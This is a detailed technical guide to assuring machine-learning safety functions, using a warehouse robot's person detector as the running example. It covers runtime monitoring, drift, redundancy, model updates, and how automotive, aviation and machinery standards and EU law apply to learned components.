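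Data drift and concept drift need different checks. A program can detect data drift by comparing new images with the training images, without knowing whether anyone is in them. This comparison may miss concept drift, because the images can look the same as before. To detect concept drift, somebody has to label recent images by the rule that now applies, or notice that an assumption has changed. In the warehouse, the simplest control is to forbid raising the robot's speed limit without going back to the HARA.

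### Installing the robot and freezing the model

Before the robot starts work at a new site, a technician compares the installation with the record of the training set-up, including the type of camera and lens, the camera's height and angle, its exposure settings and the software that prepares the images. Small differences can matter. If the camera is half a metre above the floor and the lower edge of its picture points 20° below the horizontal, the nearest visible floor is 0.5 / tan 20°, or about 1.4 metres, ahead. If the camera is tilted 5° too far upward, this distance grows to about 1.9 metres, and the picture no longer shows the floor in between or the feet of anyone standing on it, although the training pictures did. To check for this, the technician can photograph a printed board at a marked spot and compare its position, sharpness and brightness with those in a reference picture.

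The next step is to test the stopping function on site. The technical report distinguishes this from a test of the detector. Repeating the stop several times on site can show that quantities such as the braking distance stay within their limits, but person detection needs a large test database. Even if the robot stops for a dummy 20 times out of 20, the technician can rule out only miss rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. The team should also drive the robot slowly around the new site, under supervision, and check a random sample of its images for floors, clothing or lamps that the ODD does not include.

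The developers keep the model frozen after installation, so no robot learns during a shift. According to the report's introduction, continuous improvement undermines verification because the behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested. The freeze also has to cover the camera's software. An update from the camera's maker that sharpens the pictures, for example, gives the detector a new kind of input even though its parameter file is the same.

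### Monitoring the operational design domain

The warehouse can change even when the model is frozen, so the robot also needs a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks during operation whether the inputs or outputs are within accepted limits. The simplest kind measures attributes from the ODD. For example, the light sensor measures illuminance and stops the robot below 100 lux.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested such a monitor in flight at the German Aerospace Center (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025, which extends the 2023 conference paper *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain*). In their scenario, an air taxi may not land while anybody is on the landing pad. A six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera stood in for the air taxi, and mannequins for people. The ODD allowed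 altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10° of vertical, all inside a marked area. In six of the twelve flights, the team deliberately broke at least one limit by flying too high, too low or too fast, or by tilting the camera 45°.

The flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers labelled a random 587 of them, which contained 684 objects, and compared the detector's results on all of these images with its results on those within the ODD:

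| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of objects found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector did much better within its ODD, but the size of the gain partly reflects the flight plan. An aircraft that rarely leaves its ODD would benefit much less from the monitor. The detector still missed 13% of the objects within the ODD, and the monitor is not designed to reject those images. Torens and colleagues do not report how many images remained after filtering. They also had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights show which images it would reject but not whether landings became safer.

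A monitor of this kind reacts only after a limit has been crossed, and a robot that drives into a dim hall at full speed needs time to brake. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes how to learn monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD. The robot could then slow down before it reached the hall. But a learned monitor can also make systematic errors, so it needs its own test evidence.

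### Recognising unfamiliar images

Some changes affect the images without breaking any limit in the ODD. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Torens and colleagues calculated four numbers for each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. For the last flight they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. The altitude, speed and camera angle were within the limits, so checks on those alone would have accepted the blurred images. The tenfold gap in edge values made this an easy case, and a slightly greasy lens might be much harder to recognise.

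The four numbers can also be unusual in combination. The researchers therefore used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the training average while allowing for correlations. For two numbers it is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρ · z₁ · z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are, for example, brightness and edge content, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and ρ is their correlation. Suppose bright training images usually have many edges, so ρ is 0.8. An image two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An image two above in brightness but two below in edge content has a distance of 6.3, although neither value is extreme by itself. Such an image could come from a misted lens in a well-lit aisle. The developers choose a cutoff, perhaps 4, above which the monitor rejects the image. With a lower cutoff, the monitor rejects more doubtful images,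 but the robot can work less of the time.

### The price of false alarms

Every such monitor sometimes rejects a good image. At 10 images a second, the robot processes 36,000 images an hour. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them and every alarm stops the robot, there are 36 needless stops an hour. At 30 seconds each, the robot loses 18 minutes for every hour of driving. In the earlier example, the detector caused only about two needless stops an hour at a threshold of 0.01. To cause no more than one needless stop in an eight-hour shift, the monitor would have to raise at most one false alarm in 288,000 images.

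The developers could have the robot stop only after three alarms in a row, but false alarms tend to repeat because the wet patch that causes one is still there in the next image. If each alarm has an even chance of continuing into the next image, the 36 false alarms an hour come in about 18 runs. A quarter of these runs last for three images or more, which causes 4.5 needless stops an hour. If false alarms were independent, there would be only about one needless stop in 28,000 hours. Waiting for two further images also delays a justified stop by 0.2 seconds, during which a robot at full speed travels another 30 centimetres.

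A gentler response is for the robot to slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarms continue. A false alarm then delays the robot by a second or two instead of half a minute, so the staff have less reason to switch the monitor off. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition similarly suggests graceful degradation, meaning a controlled reduction in performance, when the model's output becomes less certain.

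### Wrong answers on familiar images

A monitor that checks only inputs cannot catch an error on an image that seems normal. For example, the detector may give a score near zero for a worker in dark clothes kneeling on a dark floor in ordinary light. The ODD includes all these conditions, and the image's brightness and edges are unremarkable. The technical report warns that classifiers often fail silently in this way, with incorrect but confident outputs.

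One response is to monitor the detector's outputs over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents the FAME framework, in which engineers write safety rules in a formal logic and software turns each rule into a small monitoring program. Yang and Wang tested it on a simulated car whose camera images went to YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. Their rule applied to any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object stayed in that area, the detector had to report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images.

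The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or pedestrians partly hidden by street furniture. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one, the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive images because of glare from a low sun, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

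These results are encouraging but limited. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also counted a failure when the detector's output broke the safety rule, which is nearly what the monitor checks, so a high rate of agreement is not surprising. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, from which they calculate a true rate of at most 3.6% per scenario. If a scenario lasted a minute, that could still mean two false alarms per hour of driving.

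The two failures that the monitor missed are the most relevant to the warehouse. In both, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule did not apply because it covered only objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that no real pedestrian may be classified as a statue. A simulator can check this because it has a record of what each object really is, but a monitor on a moving vehicle would need another way to know that the object is a person. Similarly, if the warehouse detector never recognises the kneeling worker, no detection disappears to trigger an alarm.

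### Limiting speed and distance without the model

For errors of this kind, the robot needs protection that does not rely on the detector's answer. The IET expects many systems to need a rule-based layer that keeps the AI component within safe limits. On the robot, an ordinary range sensor could measure the distance to the nearest object of any kind, and a conventional program could limit the speed accordingly. If the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, it can stop in time only if

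distance ≥ 0.2 · v + v² / 4

where v is its speed in metres per second. With a box 0.8 metres ahead, the robot is safe at 1 metre per second, because it needs 0.45 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres per second it needs 0.86 metres and will hit the box. The program therefore has to consider distance and speed together, and start braking while a safe stop is still possible. The technical report describes a general method for this, called barrier functions, which defines a set of conditions that the system can never leave as long as the conventional controller acts at the boundary.

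The formula assumes that the object stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.5 metres while the robot stops from full speed, so the required distance grows to about 2.4 metres. With that margin, the robot may slow down for every pallet near its path. The report points out that if simple limits are too tight, the learned component ends up behaving like the limiter and has no benefit. A compromise is to let the robot pass objects at walking pace or below. Then, if the detector misses someone, the collision is slower, and the HARA team can judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

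Once a monitor or the speed limiter has stopped the robot, somebody has to decide when it may move again. If it restarts as soon as one good image arrives, a dirty lens can make it stop and start all day. Torens and colleagues discuss this rapid switching and whether a learned function should return to use at all after it has left its ODD. For the warehouse, it would make sense to allow an automatic restart after a brief drop in light but require a technician's inspection after repeated image alarms. A stopped robot can also be a hazard, for instance in front of a fire exit, so the restart procedure should include a safe way to move it by hand.

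### Learning from alarms and incidents

Any alarm may reveal drift. When one occurs, the robot can store the images, the detector's scores and the rule or limit that triggered the stop. A rise from five lens alarms a week to 25 is a reason to clean or replace the camera before anyone looks for a fault in the model. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition recommends adding reported incidents to the test scenarios and using incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety.

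Stored alarms leave out most errors on familiar images, so the operator should also send in a random sample of ordinary images each month for people to label. If 500 images of people contain eight misses when one or two were expected, something has probably changed. The IET says developers should find out why data have drifted before retraining, because an attacker may have supplied misleading data to influence the next version.

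### Two detectors that miss the same people

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) lists redundancy and real-time monitoring among the basic tools for safety-critical design. Adding a second detector for people could reduce misses if the robot stopped whenever either detector found someone. If each detector missed 0.5% of people and their misses were independent, both would miss the same person only once in 40,000 times (0.005²).

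The earlier test gives a reason to doubt this. Crouching people were 2% of the total, and the detector missed 20% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. If the second detector has the same weakness, then

P(both miss) = Σ wₕ · aₕ · bₕ

where wₕ is the share of group h, and aₕ and bₕ are the two detectors' miss rates for it. The result is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.001 × 0.001, or about 0.0008. Both detectors miss one person in 1,250, which is 32 times as many as the simple calculation suggests. Even this assumes that their misses are independent within each group. If the second detector misses 36 of the same 40 crouching people, the pair still misses at least 0.36% of people, which is little better than one detector alone.

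Two models trained on the same data are likely to share errors because gaps in the data affect both. The data contains few crouching people in dark clothes, its labels leave out half-hidden workers, and both models can learn to rely on yellow vests to detect workers. Training the second model from a different random start helps only with weaknesses that arise by chance.

The technical report's remedy is diversity. Different teams can build the two models, using different labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors or formulations of the problem. For the robot, a heat-sensing camera would add more than a second neural network on the same pictures, because it does not depend on the contrast between clothes and floor. It has weaknesses too, such as thick winter coats that hide body heat, but they are different ones. The report suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks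 have no common cause of failure. Simulation can test only the causes that somebody has put into the simulator, so it can't rule out others. The developers should also measure how often both detectors miss the same person in real pictures, group by group, and use that figure instead of multiplying their miss rates.

### Changing the model after release

Monitoring will eventually reveal a problem that requires a new version. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition calls for developers to plan for updates from the earliest stages of design and to consider every foreseeable event that could require one, such as planned changes, anomalies and changing demands on the system. The IET also counts new hardware, such as a replacement sensor, as a change that needs assessment.

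| Trigger | Warehouse example | Main work that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Yearly retraining with recent pictures | Regression tests on every group of people |
| Anomaly | Near miss with a worker in new grey rain gear | Find the kind of input responsible, then collect new training and test pictures |
| Changed demand | Operator wants to drive at 2 metres per second | Revise the HARA, the braking calculation and the labelling rule |
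| New hardware | Camera maker discontinues the sensor | Repeat the installation checks and test on the new camera's pictures |

The developers start with an impact analysis to work out which requirements, data, tests and parts of the safety argument the change affects. The IET also includes side effects on other systems and on operators. For example, a more sensitive detector may stop the robot so often in a narrow aisle that workers start climbing around it. Sometimes the analysis shows that the developers should leave the model unchanged for now. If the grey rain gear is the only problem, the operator can buy yellow gear straight away, which gives the developers time to prepare a proper update.

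If the developers retrain the model, the data they add to reduce one risk may alter how it handles others, according to the technical report. Suppose they add pictures of crouching people and repeat the earlier test with 10,000 images. Misses fall from 30 to 9 among crouching people and from 7 to 5 among people in plain view, but rise from 45 to 60 among half-hidden people. Weighted by how common each group is, the estimated miss rate is still 0.28%, so a team that looked only at this figure would overlook the one-third increase among half-hidden people.

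Regression tests therefore compare each group's result with a limit. The IET suggests automated tests against the original pass criteria, which prevents a gradual decline over successive updates. If the limit instead allowed each version to be up to 0.2 percentage points worse than the previous one, ten updates could raise the miss rate for half-hidden people from 3% to 5% without failing a test. The test set also needs new pictures for each round of testing, as it did before the first release.

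After these tests, an independent assessor reviews the revised safety argument. The new model can first run alongside the old one on a few robots, with only the old one connected to the brakes, so that people can examine the images on which the two disagree. The technical report also raises the questions of when it is safe to update and how to detect a failed update. The natural time to update a robot is when it is parked with its drive power off. The robot should then check the new parameter file and return to the old model if the check fails.

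### Approving planned changes in advance

A full reassessment can take months, during which all hundred robots in the fleet keep the weakness that the update is meant to fix. To shorten the delay, developers and assessors can agree on certain changes before release. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition calls such an agreement a "model change protocol" but does not specify what it should contain. For the warehouse, the protocol might allow developers to add pictures of new clothing and retrain with the same network, threshold and ODD, provided that every group meets its original limit.

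The main argument for planning corrections in advance is speed. A team that expects winter clothing to change every year can prepare the data collection and the tests, so a correction might reach the robots in two weeks instead of three months. Deciding the criteria beforehand also makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. If every small correction requires a complete assessment, developers may save corrections up or avoid making them.

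The main objection is that the assessor approves a procedure without seeing the model it produces. A small addition to the data can cause a large change in behaviour, and the tests cover only weaknesses somebody has thought of. Repeated updates also increase the risk that a bad model passes by chance, as testing many versions does before release. If each of ten bad updates has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

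Advance approval is therefore easier to defend for a narrow change than for retraining in general. The protocol could make the tests stricter with each update, limit the number of updates before a full reassessment, and require an immediate return to the old version if incidents increase. It should not cover a new camera, a higher speed or a wider ODD, because each changes an assumption behind the assessor's approval. The developers would also have to check whether the law for their industry permits advance approval.

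## How automotive, aviation and machinery rules apply these practices

Most of what developers must show before release depends partly on the industry, as does whether an assessor may approve planned updates in advance. Three ISO documents cover road vehicles, and one of them, ISO/PAS 8800, deals only with AI. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance and proposed rules, while the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting an industry standard, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Machinery builders must obey EU law and can use many general safety standards, but those standards give little help with learned functions.

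| | Road vehicles | Aviation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for learned functions | ISO/PAS 8800, used with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | EASA's proposed specifications and concept papers; ARP6983/ED-324 in draft | General machinery standards; ISO/IEC TS 22440 in draft |
| Operating conditions | Definition of the input space, refined for the AI system | An ODD for each machine-learning constituent | No AI-specific method; developers borrow from the car industry |
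| Data | A life cycle for data sets, with its own safety analysis | Controls on collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness | A general data-quality model |
| Training | Principles for training and evaluation; checks on frameworks and tools | Evidence about the learning process as well as the model | No AI-specific method |
| After release | Field data, retraining and re-approval | Monitoring for drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour | Legal duties for self-evolving systems |
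| Legal force | Voluntary | Not yet binding | The law binds; the standards are voluntary |

### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. For example, ISO 26262 applies if the processor in a car's pedestrian detector overheats and stops, while ISO 21448 applies if the detector works as its developers built it but misses crouching people. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI elements. It gives developers a way to trace the misses to a cause, such as the training data, and to write requirements that address it.

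According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 is meant for functions whose safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. An engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance therefore falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, because engineers carry it out for the whole vehicle under the other standards.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) also divides each function between two standards. It places the AI system as a whole and its trained models under ISO/PAS 8800, while the vehicle function, its conventional parts and any ordinary program within the AI system stay under ISO 26262. A program that crops each camera image before the network receives it therefore falls under ISO 26262, even though a wrong crop could hide a kneeling person. Somebody has to check that the developers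 working under each standard agree on what the cropped image must contain.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers write an assurance argument for their own project, which is a structured set of claims with evidence for each. The specification does not set a minimum performance level for a detector. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Two teams could both follow the specification and accept very different miss rates, so a customer needs to read the argument and its targets as well as the claim of conformity.

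### From a hazard on the road to a data set

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned module has to establish that the car is on a suitable road. The hazard arises when the car is on a similar road close to a motorway and the module wrongly places it on the motorway. The car then offers to steer, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

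ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity (S), the driver's exposure to the situation (E) and how well the driver can control it (C). Together, these ratings give either an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or QM ("quality management"), which has no integrity level. Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard S2 (severe injuries that people would probably survive), E2 (a low-probability situation) and C2 (a driver can normally cope), which gives QM.

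The hazard is rated QM because its exposure is low. With the same severity and controllability, it would be ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. The ISO 21448 analysis in the paper does not use exposure at this stage, and it calls for further assessment because severity and controllability are both above zero. A team that stopped at the QM rating would never examine a module that could steer a car off the road.

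ISO/PAS 8800 asks developers to link each AI safety requirement to data requirements in both directions. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine AI safety requirements from the hazard but do not carry any of them through to the data. The last two rows of this table continue their example:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Do not offer hands-off driving outside the ODD |
| System | Use diverse kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside the ODD |
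| AI module | Accuracy differs by at most 2 percentage points between urban, suburban and rural roads, wet or dry |
| Test data, from the accuracy limit | At least 760 separate drives in each of the six groups |
| Test data, from the hazard | At least 300 separate stretches of road beside a motorway |

The figure of 760 is based on the assumption that the module is right about 99% of the time. With 760 drives in each of two groups, the difference between their accuracies is uncertain by about one percentage point. If the measured difference is below one point, the developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true difference is below two points.

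The last row is needed because the accuracy limit alone would not expose the original hazard. Suppose 1% of the drives in every group run beside a motorway, and the module gets all of these wrong and all others right. It would then have the same 99% accuracy in every group. The National Academies recommend that developers "surround" the operating domain with training examples that show all the ways a system could leave it, and roads beside motorways are such examples. As with the 300 crouching people, 300 stretches of these roads without an error would support a claimed error rate below 1%.

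The numbers in the nine requirements are illustrative, and they do not fit together well. One requirement sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours of driving. If the module produces five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours. The 99% limit would allow 1,800 of those to be false, so the second limit is 1,800 times as strict. Another requirement allows the car to continue if its confidence of being inside the ODD is at least 0.80. If that score is accurate, the car may continue even when there is a one-in-five chance that it is outside the ODD.

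Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate functional safety, functional insufficiencies and AI safety together, and that a QM rating should never exempt an AI component from the ISO 21448 analysis. Their reasoning is sound for hands-off driving, because the QM rating relies on a driver who may not know where the feature is safe to use. However, their example shows only that a hazard can be missed, not how often this happens, and they assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit. They also describe the exemption as a misunderstanding of the standards, so part of the remedy is applying ISO 21448 as written.

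They wrongly claim that no hazard exists under ISO 26262 where either severity or controllability has its lowest non-zero grade. Their own rating table gives ASIL B for a hazard with the highest severity, the highest exposure and the lowest non-zero controllability grade. The claim holds only where severity and controllability are both graded 1 or lower.

### A battery estimator behind a monitor

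Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE apply ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a simpler function that uses no camera. It estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery, which is how full it is as a percentage of its capacity. If the estimate is too low, the charger may keep running after the battery is full. The battery can then overheat, release gas into the passenger compartment or, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, in which the heat sustains itself.

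Skoglund and colleagues surround the learned estimator with a "safety cage", a conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. Like the separate monitor that Morikawa and Matsubara propose, the cage can take over the strict safety requirements, but only if it can intervene for every type of estimator failure. Skoglund and colleagues address some failures in the estimator itself, including an output that sticks at a plausible value, and use ISO/PAS 8800 for these.

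The researchers tested how the estimator responds to faulty inputs, using a trained network that others had published. The network receives voltage, current and temperature, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and uses 300 successive readings for each estimate. The computer stores every reading as 64 bits. In each run, the researchers fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the estimates with those from the correct data.

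Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors, followed by faults in current and temperature. Fixing a digit at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the temperature faults affected the estimates least, evidently because the network gives temperature little weight. Ranking the faults only by how much they changed the inputs would therefore have given the wrong order.

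Holding the eleventh digit at 1 turns a scaled reading of 0.4 into 1.6, which a simple range check would reject. Holding it at 0 turns 0.8 into 0.2, which is within the range. To detect this error, the monitor would need to compare the reading with something else, such as a second voltage sensor. If the monitor and the estimator share one voltage sensor, the same fault could cause errors in both.

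The experiments support checking inputs but do not test the monitor itself. They also concern stuck digits, which usually come from broken hardware. Skoglund and colleagues name two concerns specific to AI, the quality of the training data and whether those data stay valid over time, but test neither. The network was trained on six discharge cycles and tested on data from 25 °C, although the worst hazard arises during charging. These tests would therefore not have revealed a systematic error that occurs with an old battery in freezing temperatures.

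### Learning assurance in aviation

In aviation, "development assurance" means the planned activities that give confidence in a system's development. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes learning assurance as EASA's equivalent for AI. It is based on three descriptions: how people will use the system, the operational domain of the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning constituent. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the constituent's ODD must provide the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data.

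EASA sets out the process in its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02. Where conventional software follows a V, the learned part follows a W, because developers verify it once as a trained model and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer. For a model that recognises runways in camera images, the steps are roughly these:

1. The engineers allocate system requirements to the constituent and define its ODD, including the types of runway, the distances and the weather.
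2. They collect and label the data, split them into training, validation and test sets, and check them against the ODD.
3. They plan the learning process by choosing the type of model, the loss and the performance targets.
4. They train the model and tune it with the validation set.
5. They verify the trained model with the test set, which completes the first half of the W.
6. They convert the model into the form that will run on board, called the inference model.
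7. They verify the inference model on the target computer and integrate it with the other parts.
8. They verify independently that the data and the learning process were sound.
9. They verify that the finished constituent meets the requirements from the first step.

Steps 6 and 7 cover model conversion, which neither Burton's causal scheme nor the Bosch catalogue covered. They give developers a planned opportunity to find out whether, for example, rounding makes the converted model miss runways at dusk. The independent check in step 8 gives them a second chance to notice that the data lack a condition in the ODD. Neither check helps with a condition that nobody listed in step 1.

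*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that EASA states objectives without regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for reaching them. Developers can therefore choose their own methods, including new ones, but two applicants may present very different evidence for the same objective, and an authority then has to judge each case separately.

EASA (2026) wants the effort to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. For example, a software tool needs qualification if its unchecked output affects safety, but may not if engineers independently check all of its output. The agency also distinguishes four levels of AI by the human role: information processing with no link to decisions (Level 0), assistance (Level 1), cooperation under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3).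 The warehouse robot stops without human intervention, so its detector would seem to belong in Level 3, even though its only action is to bring the robot to its safe state. The level alone therefore indicates little about how much harm a wrong output could do.

### Where the aviation rules stand

None of these aviation documents is yet a binding rule for learned systems. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*).

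Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, dated March 2024, covers only Level 1 and 2 applications. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 applications, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI. It accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

The industry standard is still a draft and has fallen behind schedule. In August 2025, the joint committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is now 31 December 2026. The standard's supporting information and an analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. Kaakai, whose work on operational design domains supplied the earlier flight-envelope example, co-chairs the group, so the standard may well treat these domains in similar detail.

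The first approvals will probably be for systems that advise pilots. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerting to come first, followed by traffic detection. An overrun alert warns the crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. Approval would cover warnings to trained pilots within stated limits. A developer could not cite it as evidence that a similar model may operate the brakes by itself, because no pilot would then be able to intervene between a wrong output and the aircraft's response.

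### A person detector in a factory

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems developed the published system most similar to the warehouse robot's detector. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* describes their function, which stops a fixed robot arm when somebody comes near. The arm should keep working when an automated vehicle passes. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so that one may see a person whom another cannot.

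Since no machinery standard explained how to develop the learned part, the researchers took the life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800. They also structured their ODD like PAS 1883, the car industry's taxonomy, and filled it with values from other fields. One entry covers human walking speeds up to 1.6 metres per second and arm and leg speeds up to 2 metres per second, with a note on which people these limits apply to. They expected the first specification to be incomplete and planned to revise it after each round of tests.

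Their risk assessment required the detector to miss few people. They defined "few" by performance level b in ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard with five levels from a to e. Level b requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the same upper limit as SIL 1. They then tested the detector on 2,520 images containing 7,532 marked people, and it missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. The images deliberately included difficult cases, such as people behind boxes or completely covered by protective clothing, so this rate does not represent an ordinary working day.

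Kurzidem and colleagues next calculate how many successive images the system would have to combine. If each image gives an independent 25% chance of a miss, then

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵

holds for n = 9 or more. They point out that this works only if the misses are independent, which means that the detector has no systematic errors. Their own pictures, of somebody bending down to tie a shoe and somebody hidden behind the box they are carrying, show the kind of miss that repeats from one image to the next.

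The inequality also wrongly compares a probability with an hourly rate. The left side is the chance of missing a person in all nine images, so it must be multiplied by the number of times per hour that people approach the arm. If that happens 20 times an hour, nine images give about 8 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, eight times the limit. Eleven images would meet the limit in this calculation, but the extra images delay the stop and don't help detect the person tying a shoe.

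The researchers sorted the dangerous misses into three groups: hidden people, unusual poses and unexpected appearance. They used multiple camera views to detect hidden people and a conventional motion-detection program to detect people in unusual poses. Motion detection complements a learned detector well because it doesn't need to have seen the pose before. But it can fail when it is needed most, because somebody who has collapsed beside the arm may not move. Passing vehicles also move, so letting the motion detector stop the arm by itself would cause many of the needless stops that the learned detector was meant to prevent. The researchers did not test whether these measures work.

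Kurzidem and colleagues propose, as another example of a safety property, that slight noise in a clear image should cause at most 0.01% new errors. To support this with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 30,000 independent images without a new error, about twelve times the size of the study's test set.

The gaps they report in the machinery standards are largely practical. ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk assessment, and the standards it refers to mostly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software. They give little guidance on which models to use, how to reduce errors or which measurements would show that a detector is safe. The researchers regard ISO/IEC TS 22440 as the most promising remedy but could not yet apply it. They are helping to write it, so their difficulties with this detector may influence its content.

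Their life cycle also allows a team to renegotiate a safety requirement that the learned component can't meet. This is reasonable if another protective device, such as a light curtain around the arm, covers the risk. Letting the component miss more people without that protection would be dangerous, because the risk assessment that set the limit has not changed.

### What EU law adds

The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer has to follow EU machinery law to sell machines in the EU. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. As adopted in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer of such a component has to involve a notified body in certifying it. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess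 products.

The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves as intended. A machine with such a control system must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. The system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year to show that the machine conforms. For the warehouse robot, the data could include the detector's scores and the braking commands that followed.

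It is less clear whether the wording covers a frozen detector, which learned its behaviour in training but no longer changes. The purpose of the rule supports including it, because the faults that make a learned function hard to assess, such as gaps in the training data, exist whether or not the function continues to learn. A manufacturer could still argue that the wording excludes it. A cautious developer would ask a notified body early, since the answer determines who has to examine the robot.

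A notified body's certificate covers the type that the body examined. If the developers retrain the detector, they must inform the body of any change that could affect conformity. They cannot assume that a model change protocol agreed with a private assessor replaces this step. Buyers comparing products should check whether a certificate names the trained model and its version, or only the camera, the computer or the development process.

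The AI Act adds data governance duties for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It gives no figure for "sufficiently representative". Developers must also document where the data came from and how the data were labelled, and look for gaps and biases. These duties overlap heavily with what AMLAS and the technical report recommend, so a team that kept a thorough data log would have much of the evidence.

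Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In aviation, the duties apply to manufacturers through EASA's own rules, which is why EASA issued NPA 2025-07. A machine builder has to check in the amended text whether the duties apply to its product directly or through machinery law.

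### Specifying data by scenario

The National Academies found in a 2025 report that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. The components rely on statistical assumptions that give rare events little weight, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. This finding applies to all three sectors, whatever stage their rules have reached.

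The proposed remedy changes the V-model at its first step. Engineers divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as "a worker kneels in a dim aisle", and set an accuracy target for each according to the possible harm. They then specify how much training data each scenario needs and how the data must vary. A separate team writes its own data requirements for verification. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, this suggests that the requirements are valid.

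The engineers estimate how much data they need by training the model on increasing numbers of examples and plotting the results as a learning curve. Suppose the detector misses 8% of kneeling workers after training on 1,000 pictures of them and 4% after training on 4,000. If the miss rate continues to halve each time the data quadruple, reaching 1% would take 64,000 pictures. A team that knows this at the start can compare the cost of collecting them with that of a heat-sensing camera or a slower robot.

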